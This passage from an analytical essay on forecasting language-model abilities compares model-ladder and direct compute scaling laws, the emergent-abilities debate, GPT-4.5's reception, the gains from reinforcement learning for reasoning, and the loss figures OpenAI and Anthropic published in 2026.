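Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the two-step method much more fully, using eight benchmarks and publishing the error for each. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of text for each size. From these they predicted the scores of two open models from the OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, and one with 13 billion, trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took 5.2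 × 10^21 FLOP, just under 1% of the compute used to train the two large models combined.

Meta had started from compute, but Bhagia and colleagues started from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, because both OLMo models had far more text per parameter than Chinchilla. For MMLU, they fitted

L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

where L is the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte of text. When L is very high, the second equation gives an accuracy of 26%, about what guessing would achieve. For the 7B model, the first equation gives L ≈ 0.21 + 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.75, and the second turns this into an accuracy of about 52%. The model's actual score was about 49%. The published constants are rounded, which is enough to explain most of the gap, since the researchers' own forecast was off by only 0.6 points. If rounding an exponent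 to two decimals can move a forecast by a couple of points, the small runs have to determine the exponents very precisely.

The second step also magnifies errors more on some benchmarks than on others. At the 7B model's level, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss changes the forecast by about 0.8 points on MMLU and 1.7 points on HellaSwag.

These are the errors in percentage points, next to those of a direct law from compute to accuracy that Krajewski and colleagues tested a year later:

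| Benchmark | Type of question | Bhagia and colleagues, 7B | Bhagia and colleagues, 13B | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 0.6 | 0.3 | – |
| HellaSwag | Sensible endings for a scene | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1.2 | 1.7 | – |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 3.1 | 3.5 | – |
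| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 5.2 | 3.7 | – |
| ARC Easy | School science | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.7 |
| SciQ | Science exams | – | – | 0.5 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | – | – | 1.2 |
| WebQS | Facts | – | – | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | – | – | 2.6 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | – | – | 2.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | – | – | 5.6 |
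| HumanEval | Programming | – | – | 1.7 |
| LBPP | Harder programming | – | – | 1.5 |

The ladder did worst on ARC Challenge, where Meta had reported that its own forecast was only slightly too low. The ladder's forecasts were too low by more than 10 points, even though it extrapolated much less far than Meta did. Its largest run used about 1/80 of the 7B model's compute and 1/200 of the 13B model's. Accurate forecasts from one set of small models therefore don't guarantee accurate forecasts from another, even on the same benchmark.

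Some of the differences between benchmarks are due to noise. MMLU has more than 14,000 questions and OpenBookQA only 500, so chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about 0.4 points on MMLU and 2.2 on OpenBookQA. Bhagia and colleagues also measured how much the results of their largest small model fluctuated over its last ten saved copies. On benchmarks where the model's loss fluctuated more, the conversion from loss to accuracy tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.82. A developer can run this check in advance to find out which forecasts to distrust. The researchers left out BoolQ and WinoGrande because they were noisier, so the eight benchmarks in the table are the less noisy ones.

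The choice of loss mattered just as much. If Bhagia and colleagues had used ordinary loss on web text instead of loss on the correct answers, the error on ARC Challenge for the 7B model would have shrunk from 10.4 points to 0.9, but the error on HellaSwag would have grown from 1.2 to 3.7. They recommend loss on the correct answers as a general rule, because web text may have little in common with a new task. But nobody could be sure which loss would predict a given benchmark better until the large models had been scored.

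The same ladder predicted the scores of a 32B OLMo model trained with more than 200 times the ladder's total compute. The errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. All these forecasts were for models at the end of their main pretraining stage, before OLMo's second stage and any post-training.

### One step or two

Krajewski and colleagues skip the intermediate loss. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fit

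−ln Q = A/C^α

where C is training compute and Q is accuracy. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. If guessing gives 25% and a model gets 70%, then Q = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. The formula resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's HumanEval forecast, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates and Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the average.

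The full set of experiments included 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of the larger ones. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. Even a smaller error can still be serious on a hard benchmark. On LBPP, where the models scored low, the error was 1.5 points, or 13% of their actual scores.

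In a separate comparison on the same models, the direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the second step, which magnifies any error in the first.

Bhagia and colleagues got the opposite result. When they merged their two equations into one, the average error rose above 30 points, and for CommonsenseQA the merged equation predicted the same accuracy whatever the size of the model. But they had to fit its seven free constants to only the 16 finished ladder models, whereas in the two-step version they could fit the S-curve to about 1,400 measurements, most of them from unfinished models. Krajewski and colleagues' law has two constants, A and α, so it needs far fewer models. The simpler formula seems the better choice if the developer keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters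 fixed, at least for short extrapolations. Nobody has shown that it would stay accurate over an extrapolation like Meta's, and the largest of these runs used about a thousandth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute.

The law also depends on the training text. Krajewski and colleagues normally trained their models on text that included code and mathematics. When they used C4, a collection of web pages, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance level. A forecaster who knew only the compute would have wrongly expected these models to write working programs.

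### How often scores follow a curve

These tests mostly used popular benchmarks on which models improve fairly steadily. The finding by Lourie, Hu and Cho that only 39% of tasks improve predictably comes from a wider set. They reused results from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, who had tested models on 46 tasks, including school science, reading comprehension and questions from the admission test for American law schools. For each task, Lourie, Hu and Cho checked whether the scores lay close to the line

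y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score and x is the loss on held-out text.

This test is stricter than a forecast in that a task counts as irregular if its scores stay flat and then climb in an S-curve, even though Meta's second step uses that shape. But it is also more lenient, because a curve that fits a set of finished models may have been impossible to find from the small models alone.

Some of the irregular tasks might look regular with better data. One set of law-school questions has only 230 items, so a model that guesses among four options will often score 3 points above or below 25% by luck. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's models because their losses were too similar. The trend was easier to see in another group's models, which covered a wider range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better techniques might overcome these problems, and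 describe forecasts as unreliable "under current practice".

Their result on the choice of data is harder to explain as noise. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection, on CoQA, a test in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on code in 100 programming languages. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains more code, so models trained on it predict code better than C4 models of similar general ability, and therefore have lower CoQA scores at a given loss on code.

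A developer that keeps its data fixed and only adds compute can avoid this problem by always measuring loss on the same text. But developers usually change their data from one generation of models to the next, and Meta's S-curve combined two generations.

Averaging over many tasks also gives a smoother trend, because irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel out. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error over 17 tasks. Such a prediction is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model will be better overall, but less useful to a safety team worried about one particular ability.

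Lourie and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that benchmark forecasts have the same tuning problems as loss forecasts, but worse, because errors can enter at several stages of training and in every evaluation.

### Why wrong answers affect accuracy

The dependence on wrong answers that Schaeffer and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests can make a score fall even while the loss on the right answer improves. Suppose that three models of increasing size answer the same question with four options, of which A is correct:

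| Model | A (correct) | B | C | D | Loss on the correct answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.20 | A, right |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.92 | B, wrong |
| Large | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.51 | A, right |

The loss falls steadily, and a formula could have predicted it, but the score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The medium model has learned enough to rule out C and D, but has moved more of their probability to B than to A. If it had spread the remaining 0.60 evenly over the three wrong options, each would have had 0.20 and it would have chosen A. So a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 may or may not choose it, and the choice is certain to be right only when that probability is above 0.50.

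Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such accidents don't cancel out, even over thousands of questions, because a change in a wrong option's probability affects the score only if that option is close to overtaking the right one. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. That may be possible for some benchmarks, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude.

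Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing their loss with one that takes the wrong options into account. The forecasts for the 7B model improved on four of the eight benchmarks, but the error on MMLU rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points. The new loss stays within a very narrow range, so a small error in predicting it in the first step causes a large error in the accuracy predicted in the second. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%.

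### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities that small models lack and larger ones have "emergent abilities". If such sudden jumps in ability are a real property of the models, a developer could train many small models, see no progress on a task, and then be surprised that a large one can do it.

Rylan Schaeffer and other researchers replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others, and earns a point only if all five are right. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A tester who counted correct digits would see steady progress. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. If p is 30%, the model would get only 0.2% of the sums right, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 100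 sums.

In 2024, Du and colleagues found that the jumps on MMLU and C-Eval remained under smoother measures, which suggests that the scoring rule isn't the whole explanation. They also found that models of different sizes start to improve at about the same loss threshold. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite later work in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent" after a change of measure.

Bhagia and colleagues' OLMo models offer a useful test of these views because the researchers gave them the same questions in two formats. For the forecasts in the table, they calculated the loss on the text of each option separately and counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Scores in this format rose smoothly from the smallest models up. In the other format, the model sees all the options and answers with a letter. Each of the two large models at first scored no better than guessing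 in this format, then improved rapidly on every benchmark at nearly the same time, after about 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and about 20,000 for the 13B model.

By the 6ND rule, both models had then used about the same compute, 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP for the smaller and 1.3 × 10^22 for the larger. By the Chinchilla formula, both had a loss of about 2.13. The formula's constants come from different training text, so the value itself means little, but the agreement between the two models is what Du and colleagues' explanation predicts. The smooth rise in the other format supports Schaeffer's side. The models' knowledge of the subjects grew gradually, and what appeared suddenly was probably the ability to match an answer to its letter. (Two models are a small sample, and both step counts are approximate.)

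Either way, a developer could not have forecast the lettered scores from the ladder alone. Its largest run used only 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so none of the small models reached the jump. Bhagia and colleagues did predict the lettered MMLU scores to within 0.4 points, but only by using results from the first half of the 7B model's training and the first quarter of the 13B model's.

The main practical benefit of Schaeffer's argument is that a smoother measure can give early warning. A jump in the original score still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for a model that gets four digits out of five right, and an attacker has little use for most of a working exploit. Forecasters can predict loss fairly well, so Du and colleagues' threshold would help them more if they knew where it was. But they can locate it only after some model has crossed it.

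### New methods in 2026

Of the several new ways to forecast scores that researchers proposed in 2026, the most useful for planning needs only the pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of several thousand models and measured how well the best ones did at each level of compute. They fitted an S-curve that 98% of the models should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, this upper boundary is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, 54% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH, and 42% on GPQA. Because most of the models had been through post-training, the boundary includes its effects, which Meta's method and the ladder leave out.

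Zhang and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to older models and comparing it with newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That check can't detect a curve that is far too high, since every model would fall below it, but a second measure that accounts for distance from the curve was also stable. The curve shifted on mathematics, where its estimated value for models with 13 billion parameters on the hardest MATH questions rose from 3% at the start of the period to 94% at the end. No forecast based on early models and compute alone could have anticipated this, and much of the rise probably came from better post-training, including reinforcement learning. The researchers also compared old and new models only where their compute overlapped, so the results provide little evidence about a model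 larger than any before it.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on the histories of 144 training runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the scores for the rest. It uses the earlier scores and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual words of held-out text, whereas a scaling law would use only the average loss. Its average error was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for S-curves based on loss, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss. The network also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on a model with a different design.

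The network gives a range with each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the actual score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. Meta and Bhagia and colleagues published single predicted scores, which makes it harder to judge whether a given miss was surprisingly large. The network can't help a developer decide whether to start a run, because it forecasts only after training has begun. For Llama 3.1 405B, the first 20% of training would have taken about two weeks of computing. That would leave most of the run to prepare safety measures, though the forecast would cover only the base model.

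A third method looks for signs of progress in models that can't yet solve a problem. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the model a solution written by an expert and measure how well the model predicts each step. One of their 80 measures counts how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely ones. A model that has never solved the problem can still predict parts of the solution well, so the method could help with tasks like the 15 HumanEval problems that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 forecast. The method requires an expert's solution, which may be expensive to obtain for difficult scientific work.

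Patel and colleagues tested the forecasts on a single 7B model, OLMo 3. They fitted curves to its first 80,000 training steps and predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The new measure gave an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a method based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. On HellaSwag the errors were 0.3, 9.4 and 10.5 points. But the new measure did best on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while compute alone gave almost exactly the right score. The ten benchmarks are also fairly easy. On harder tests such as GPQA, Patel and colleagues showed that the measure follows a smooth curve during pretraining, but they didn't forecast the scores.

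None of these three papers reports a forecast made before a frontier model was trained, and neither does the October 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues, whose largest model had 268 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues fit an upper boundary to the GPQA scores of leading closed models, but only after those models were released. The methods in the other two papers need copies of the model saved early in training, which leading companies rarely share with outsiders. A company could apply these methods to its own next model and publish the forecast during training, as Marin did with its loss.

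## GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

Nearly all of these methods forecast what a model can do at the end of pretraining. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had the lowest loss of any OpenAI model up to then. But it did worse in mathematics and on some programming tests than a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason. People often cite GPT-4.5 as a failure of forecasting, and whether they are right depends on which forecast they mean.

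### Expectations for Orion

OpenAI staff called the model Orion during development. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an April 2025 talk in which they explained that each whole GPT number stands for a 100-fold increase, so half a step is a tenfold increase (10 × 10 = 100). tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates that GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2.5 × 10^26. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on the same talk, the team wanted a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, which can't be checked as a forecast because there is no agreed unit of smartness.

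In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's models were improving more slowly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Orion model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, The Information's sources said that OpenAI's Orion model improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and that it wasn't consistently better at programming. Bloomberg then cited two people who said Orion had fallen short of the performance OpenAI wanted, in a report republished by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. Orion did badly on programming questions it hadn't been trained on, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it with. The same week, Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, as telling Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

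In December, the Wall Street Journal reported that the project's official name was GPT-5. According to OODA Loop's *The next great leap in AI is behind schedule and crazy expensive*, Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024, and OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each of which ran into new problems. Two former employees later told Fortune the same thing about the name (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). The reports rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people, but they agree with one another, and people at OpenAI had probably hoped for more from the model.

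If OpenAI did plan Orion as GPT-5, the model disappointed partly because it had only about ten times GPT-4's compute, rather than the 100 times that the company's own convention called for.

Orion reportedly matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training, which is less worrying than Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) suggests. The article treats this as a bad sign because models improve fastest early on. But a fifth of a run with ten times GPT-4's compute is only twice GPT-4's compute, so a model at that point should be about as good as GPT-4 or slightly better.

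### Results at release

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned on release day that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks". These are some of the scores, in percent, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), next to those of GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
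| MMMLU (academic knowledge in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and scored almost four times as high on AIME, so the extra pretraining clearly helped. It was best at recalling facts, which a model learns mostly in pretraining. On the three tests where working through a problem in steps helps, it scored lower than o3-mini, which according to tmychow costs a fiftieth as much.

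GPT-4.5 cost developers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, Kahn reports, but OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers on only 57 to 63% of queries. OpenAI's technical paper at first described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", but the company deleted the line within hours. In its *GPT-4.5 system card*, OpenAI rated the model's risk as "low" for both cyberattacks and autonomous action. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers.

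### Evidence of a missed loss forecast

OpenAI may still have predicted GPT-4.5's loss accurately. It never published a numerical forecast for the model, so outsiders can't compare one with the result, as they could for GPT-4.

The best evidence that the forecast was right is a release-day interview, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025). Chen said that OpenAI projects performance from all its earlier models and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection for ten times the scale. He saw no drop in returns. But Chen was promoting the model and gave no figures. He also said that OpenAI named the model 4.5 because its performance matched what a 4.5 should be. If OpenAI first planned it as GPT-5 and picked the new name after seeing the results, the match between the name and the results is weak evidence that the forecast was right.

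The talk in April is consistent with Chen's account. Lockwood quotes staff as saying that they can predict the test loss, and that a lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". They had forecast the loss but not the abilities that would come with it. Deciphr AI's notes quote one staff member as saying that some of the model's abilities "were not in anyone's bingo card".

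In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models on its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and GPT-4.5 had 0.876. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by less than half as much (about 0.034) from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Scaling laws predict smaller falls each time, but if both steps were tenfold increases in compute, the Chinchilla formula predicts that the second fall would be about 70% as large as the first. So GPT-4.5 may have done somewhat worse than a simple trend would suggest.

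This is weak evidence, though. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute of any of the three models, and they differ in more than compute. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

tmychow tried a check on benchmark scores instead, fitting a relation between pretraining compute and scores to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. Extrapolated to GPT-4.5, it gave scores no higher than the actual ones. The check is generous to OpenAI, since GPT-4.5 may have had better training methods than Llama 3, and tmychow made it after the results were known. But it does count against the idea that pretraining had stopped working. On the public evidence, OpenAI missed an expectation about how useful the model would be, and nobody has shown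 that it missed its forecast of the loss.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

A correct loss forecast would still have been a poor guide to which OpenAI model was the most capable. In December 2026, Kaplan compared the losses of several models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Kaplan used AECI, a version that Anthropic calculates internally. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, gives his figures:

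| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three | 140 |

(Each company measures loss on its own data, so the losses of the Claude models can't be compared with OpenAI's.)

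Someone who knew the exact losses of the four OpenAI models would have ranked GPT-4.5 first, well ahead of o3, with o1 and GPT-4o tied for last. By AECI, o3 is first and GPT-4.5 is third. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in ability, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale.

Kaplan works for a competitor and was arguing against OpenAI's proposal to limit loss, so his index is worth checking against the public one. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.8 and, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, o3 at 146.8. The difference is 18 points, compared with 22 on Kaplan's index, and is still far larger than the margins of error.

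Loss is still of some use here. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long stage of reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. But a safety team needs an upper bound on what a model can do, and according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan thinks loss tends to give only a lower bound.

### How reasoning training raises ability without lowering loss

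Reasoning models get most of their advantage from reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this:

1. The model receives a problem with an answer that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. It writes many attempts, each with its working.
2. The program marks each attempt as right or wrong.
3. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed ones less probable.

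After training on many thousands of problems, the model has learned to split a task into steps, check its work and start again when something looks wrong.

The loss in Kaplan's comparison doesn't reflect any of this, because developers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning starts. Measuring it afterwards probably wouldn't help much. Loss depends on the probabilities a model gives to text that somebody else wrote, and finished code or a published article seldom includes its author's false starts. A model that has learned to make false starts and recover from them therefore isn't necessarily better at predicting the next word of the finished version.

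The second source of the gain is the length of the answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and can tell when a solution is right. If it has room for ten independent attempts, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%, with no change to its parameters. The actual gain is smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts aren't independent. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer answers, which were about 30 times as long in one example. He attributes a smaller part to better answers of the same length.

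What a reasoning model can do depends on how much computation the user pays for, so a forecaster has to specify that amount as well as the model.

### Forecasts of the gains from reinforcement learning

The most thorough attempt to forecast these gains is a 2025 study by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solves:

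R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

As an example, take two training recipes that both start at 20%, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point after 2,000 chip-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 70% and gets halfway after 8,000:

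| Chip-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 8,000 | 52% | 45% |
| 32,000 | 58% | 60% |
| 128,000 | 59% | 67% |

A developer who stopped at 8,000 chip-hours and compared scores would choose the wrong recipe. Fitting the curve to the early scores could prevent this mistake if those scores are precise enough to estimate the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that some choices in the training method change the ceiling, but many mainly change how fast the model approaches it. They combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL.

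The researchers tested their forecasts on two long runs. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 chip-hours and extended it to 45,000. The scores stayed close to the curve in both runs.

So reinforcement learning can be predictable, but these forecasts cover increases of two to three times, compared with 1,000 times for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding. The researchers also forecast the rest of a run from its own beginning, so a developer would have to start the run first. The held-out problems were of the same kind as the training problems. A model that trains on mathematics may also get better at finding security flaws, and this curve wouldn't show that.

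### Ord's comparison of training and inference

In October 2025, Ord asked more broadly how much further reinforcement learning could go. He used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. One plots o1's AIME score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer.

With 100 times as much inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or about half as much. At that rate, reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold increase to match a 100-fold increase in inference. A later chart for o3 fits this fairly well, with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raising the score from 26% to 88%.

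Ord then compared inference and reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier research suggests that 100 times as much pretraining compute, the increase over a full GPT generation, improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so the same improvement would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

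Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives a reason for such poor returns. A model in pretraining learns something from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right. The essay estimates that the model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

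Scaling up reinforcement learning still added little to total compute at first because it started so small. If it took 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, the tenfold increase raised the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the compute used for pretraining, or by 9%. Once the two stages use the same amount, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord thought that xAI, the maker of Grok 4, had reached this point by July 2025 and that the other leading companies were close. He expected perhaps one more jump that would take little extra compute.

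Ord's figures are rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so he had to infer the scale, and because both charts show results on a single mathematics competition. He also treats training and inference as substitutes, although training can raise the highest score a model can reach, however long it reasons. A developer can also train a model on the results of its own long reasoning, so money spent once on inference can have a lasting benefit. Finally, Ord's trend applies to a fixed method, but Khatri and colleagues found that a better method can raise the limit on performance.

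Progress didn't slow after Ord's essay. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, an ECI of 161.7, almost 12 points above GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. But this doesn't refute Ord, because pretraining had started to improve again. thezvi notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, began to fall with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-5.5 was close to GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5's loss was lower than GPT-4o's by a similar amount, and those two models are 10 AECI points apart, so better pretraining could account for much of GPT-5.5 Pro's gain. The similar gains could also be a coincidence, since ECI and AECI are different indexes and GPT-5.5 Pro also had newer post-training.

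GPT-5.5 Pro also extends Kaplan's comparison. It has about the same loss as GPT-4.5 and scores roughly 25 points higher.

### Pretraining as a foundation for reasoning

Many researchers think pretraining still matters despite Kaplan's figures, because pretraining and reinforcement learning multiply each other's effects, so a better base model gains more from the same reinforcement learning. Chen told Kantrowitz that a model needs knowledge before it can learn to reason, and OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 at release as a stronger foundation for future reasoning models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it.

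Khatri and colleagues provide some of the better evidence for this view. They used the same reinforcement learning recipe on two base models, and the larger one reached a much higher ceiling. It passed the smaller one's final score with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two models differ in size and design as well as in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a lower loss. It does mean that a developer can't assume a ceiling estimated from reinforcement learning on a small model will apply to a large one.

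OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that groundbreaking results began once it moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but doubts that it proves the lower loss caused the results, since everything else about the models was improving too.

The direct test would be to give the base models of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning and compare the results, but OpenAI hasn't published one. Cost was probably an obstacle, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of long attempts, and GPT-4.5 was very expensive to run. OpenAI also had a cheaper way to get a good model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that GPT-4.5 took around $200 million of pretraining and $2 million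 of post-training. With newer techniques, a model with the same $2 million of post-training could match its overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining.

On this view, companies neglected pretraining for a while because extra money was better spent on reasoning. Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up", according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* He expected the easy gains from reasoning to run out, after which each further gain would require multiplying the compute, as gains in pretraining already do.

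A large base model can also be used to improve other models. Bloomberg's sources said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, trained in 2024, was better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have been given its size and cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis replied that the model had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic kept it in-house to write training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, thinks both accounts are probably true, because Anthropic would have sold a dramatically better model at a high price. If SemiAnalysis is right, some of Anthropic's spending on pretraining Opus improved Sonnet, and a forecast based only on Sonnet's own compute and loss would have missed that contribution.

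## The loss records OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki that gives the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. For almost two years before that, outsiders who argued about GPT-4.5 had to guess its loss. Pachocki released the figures to support a proposal that developers agree not to push loss below certain limits until they can monitor their models better. He also made a forecast that nobody can check yet. Kaplan published a loss curve for Anthropic's models on December 4.

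### OpenAI's losses and the abilities that came with them

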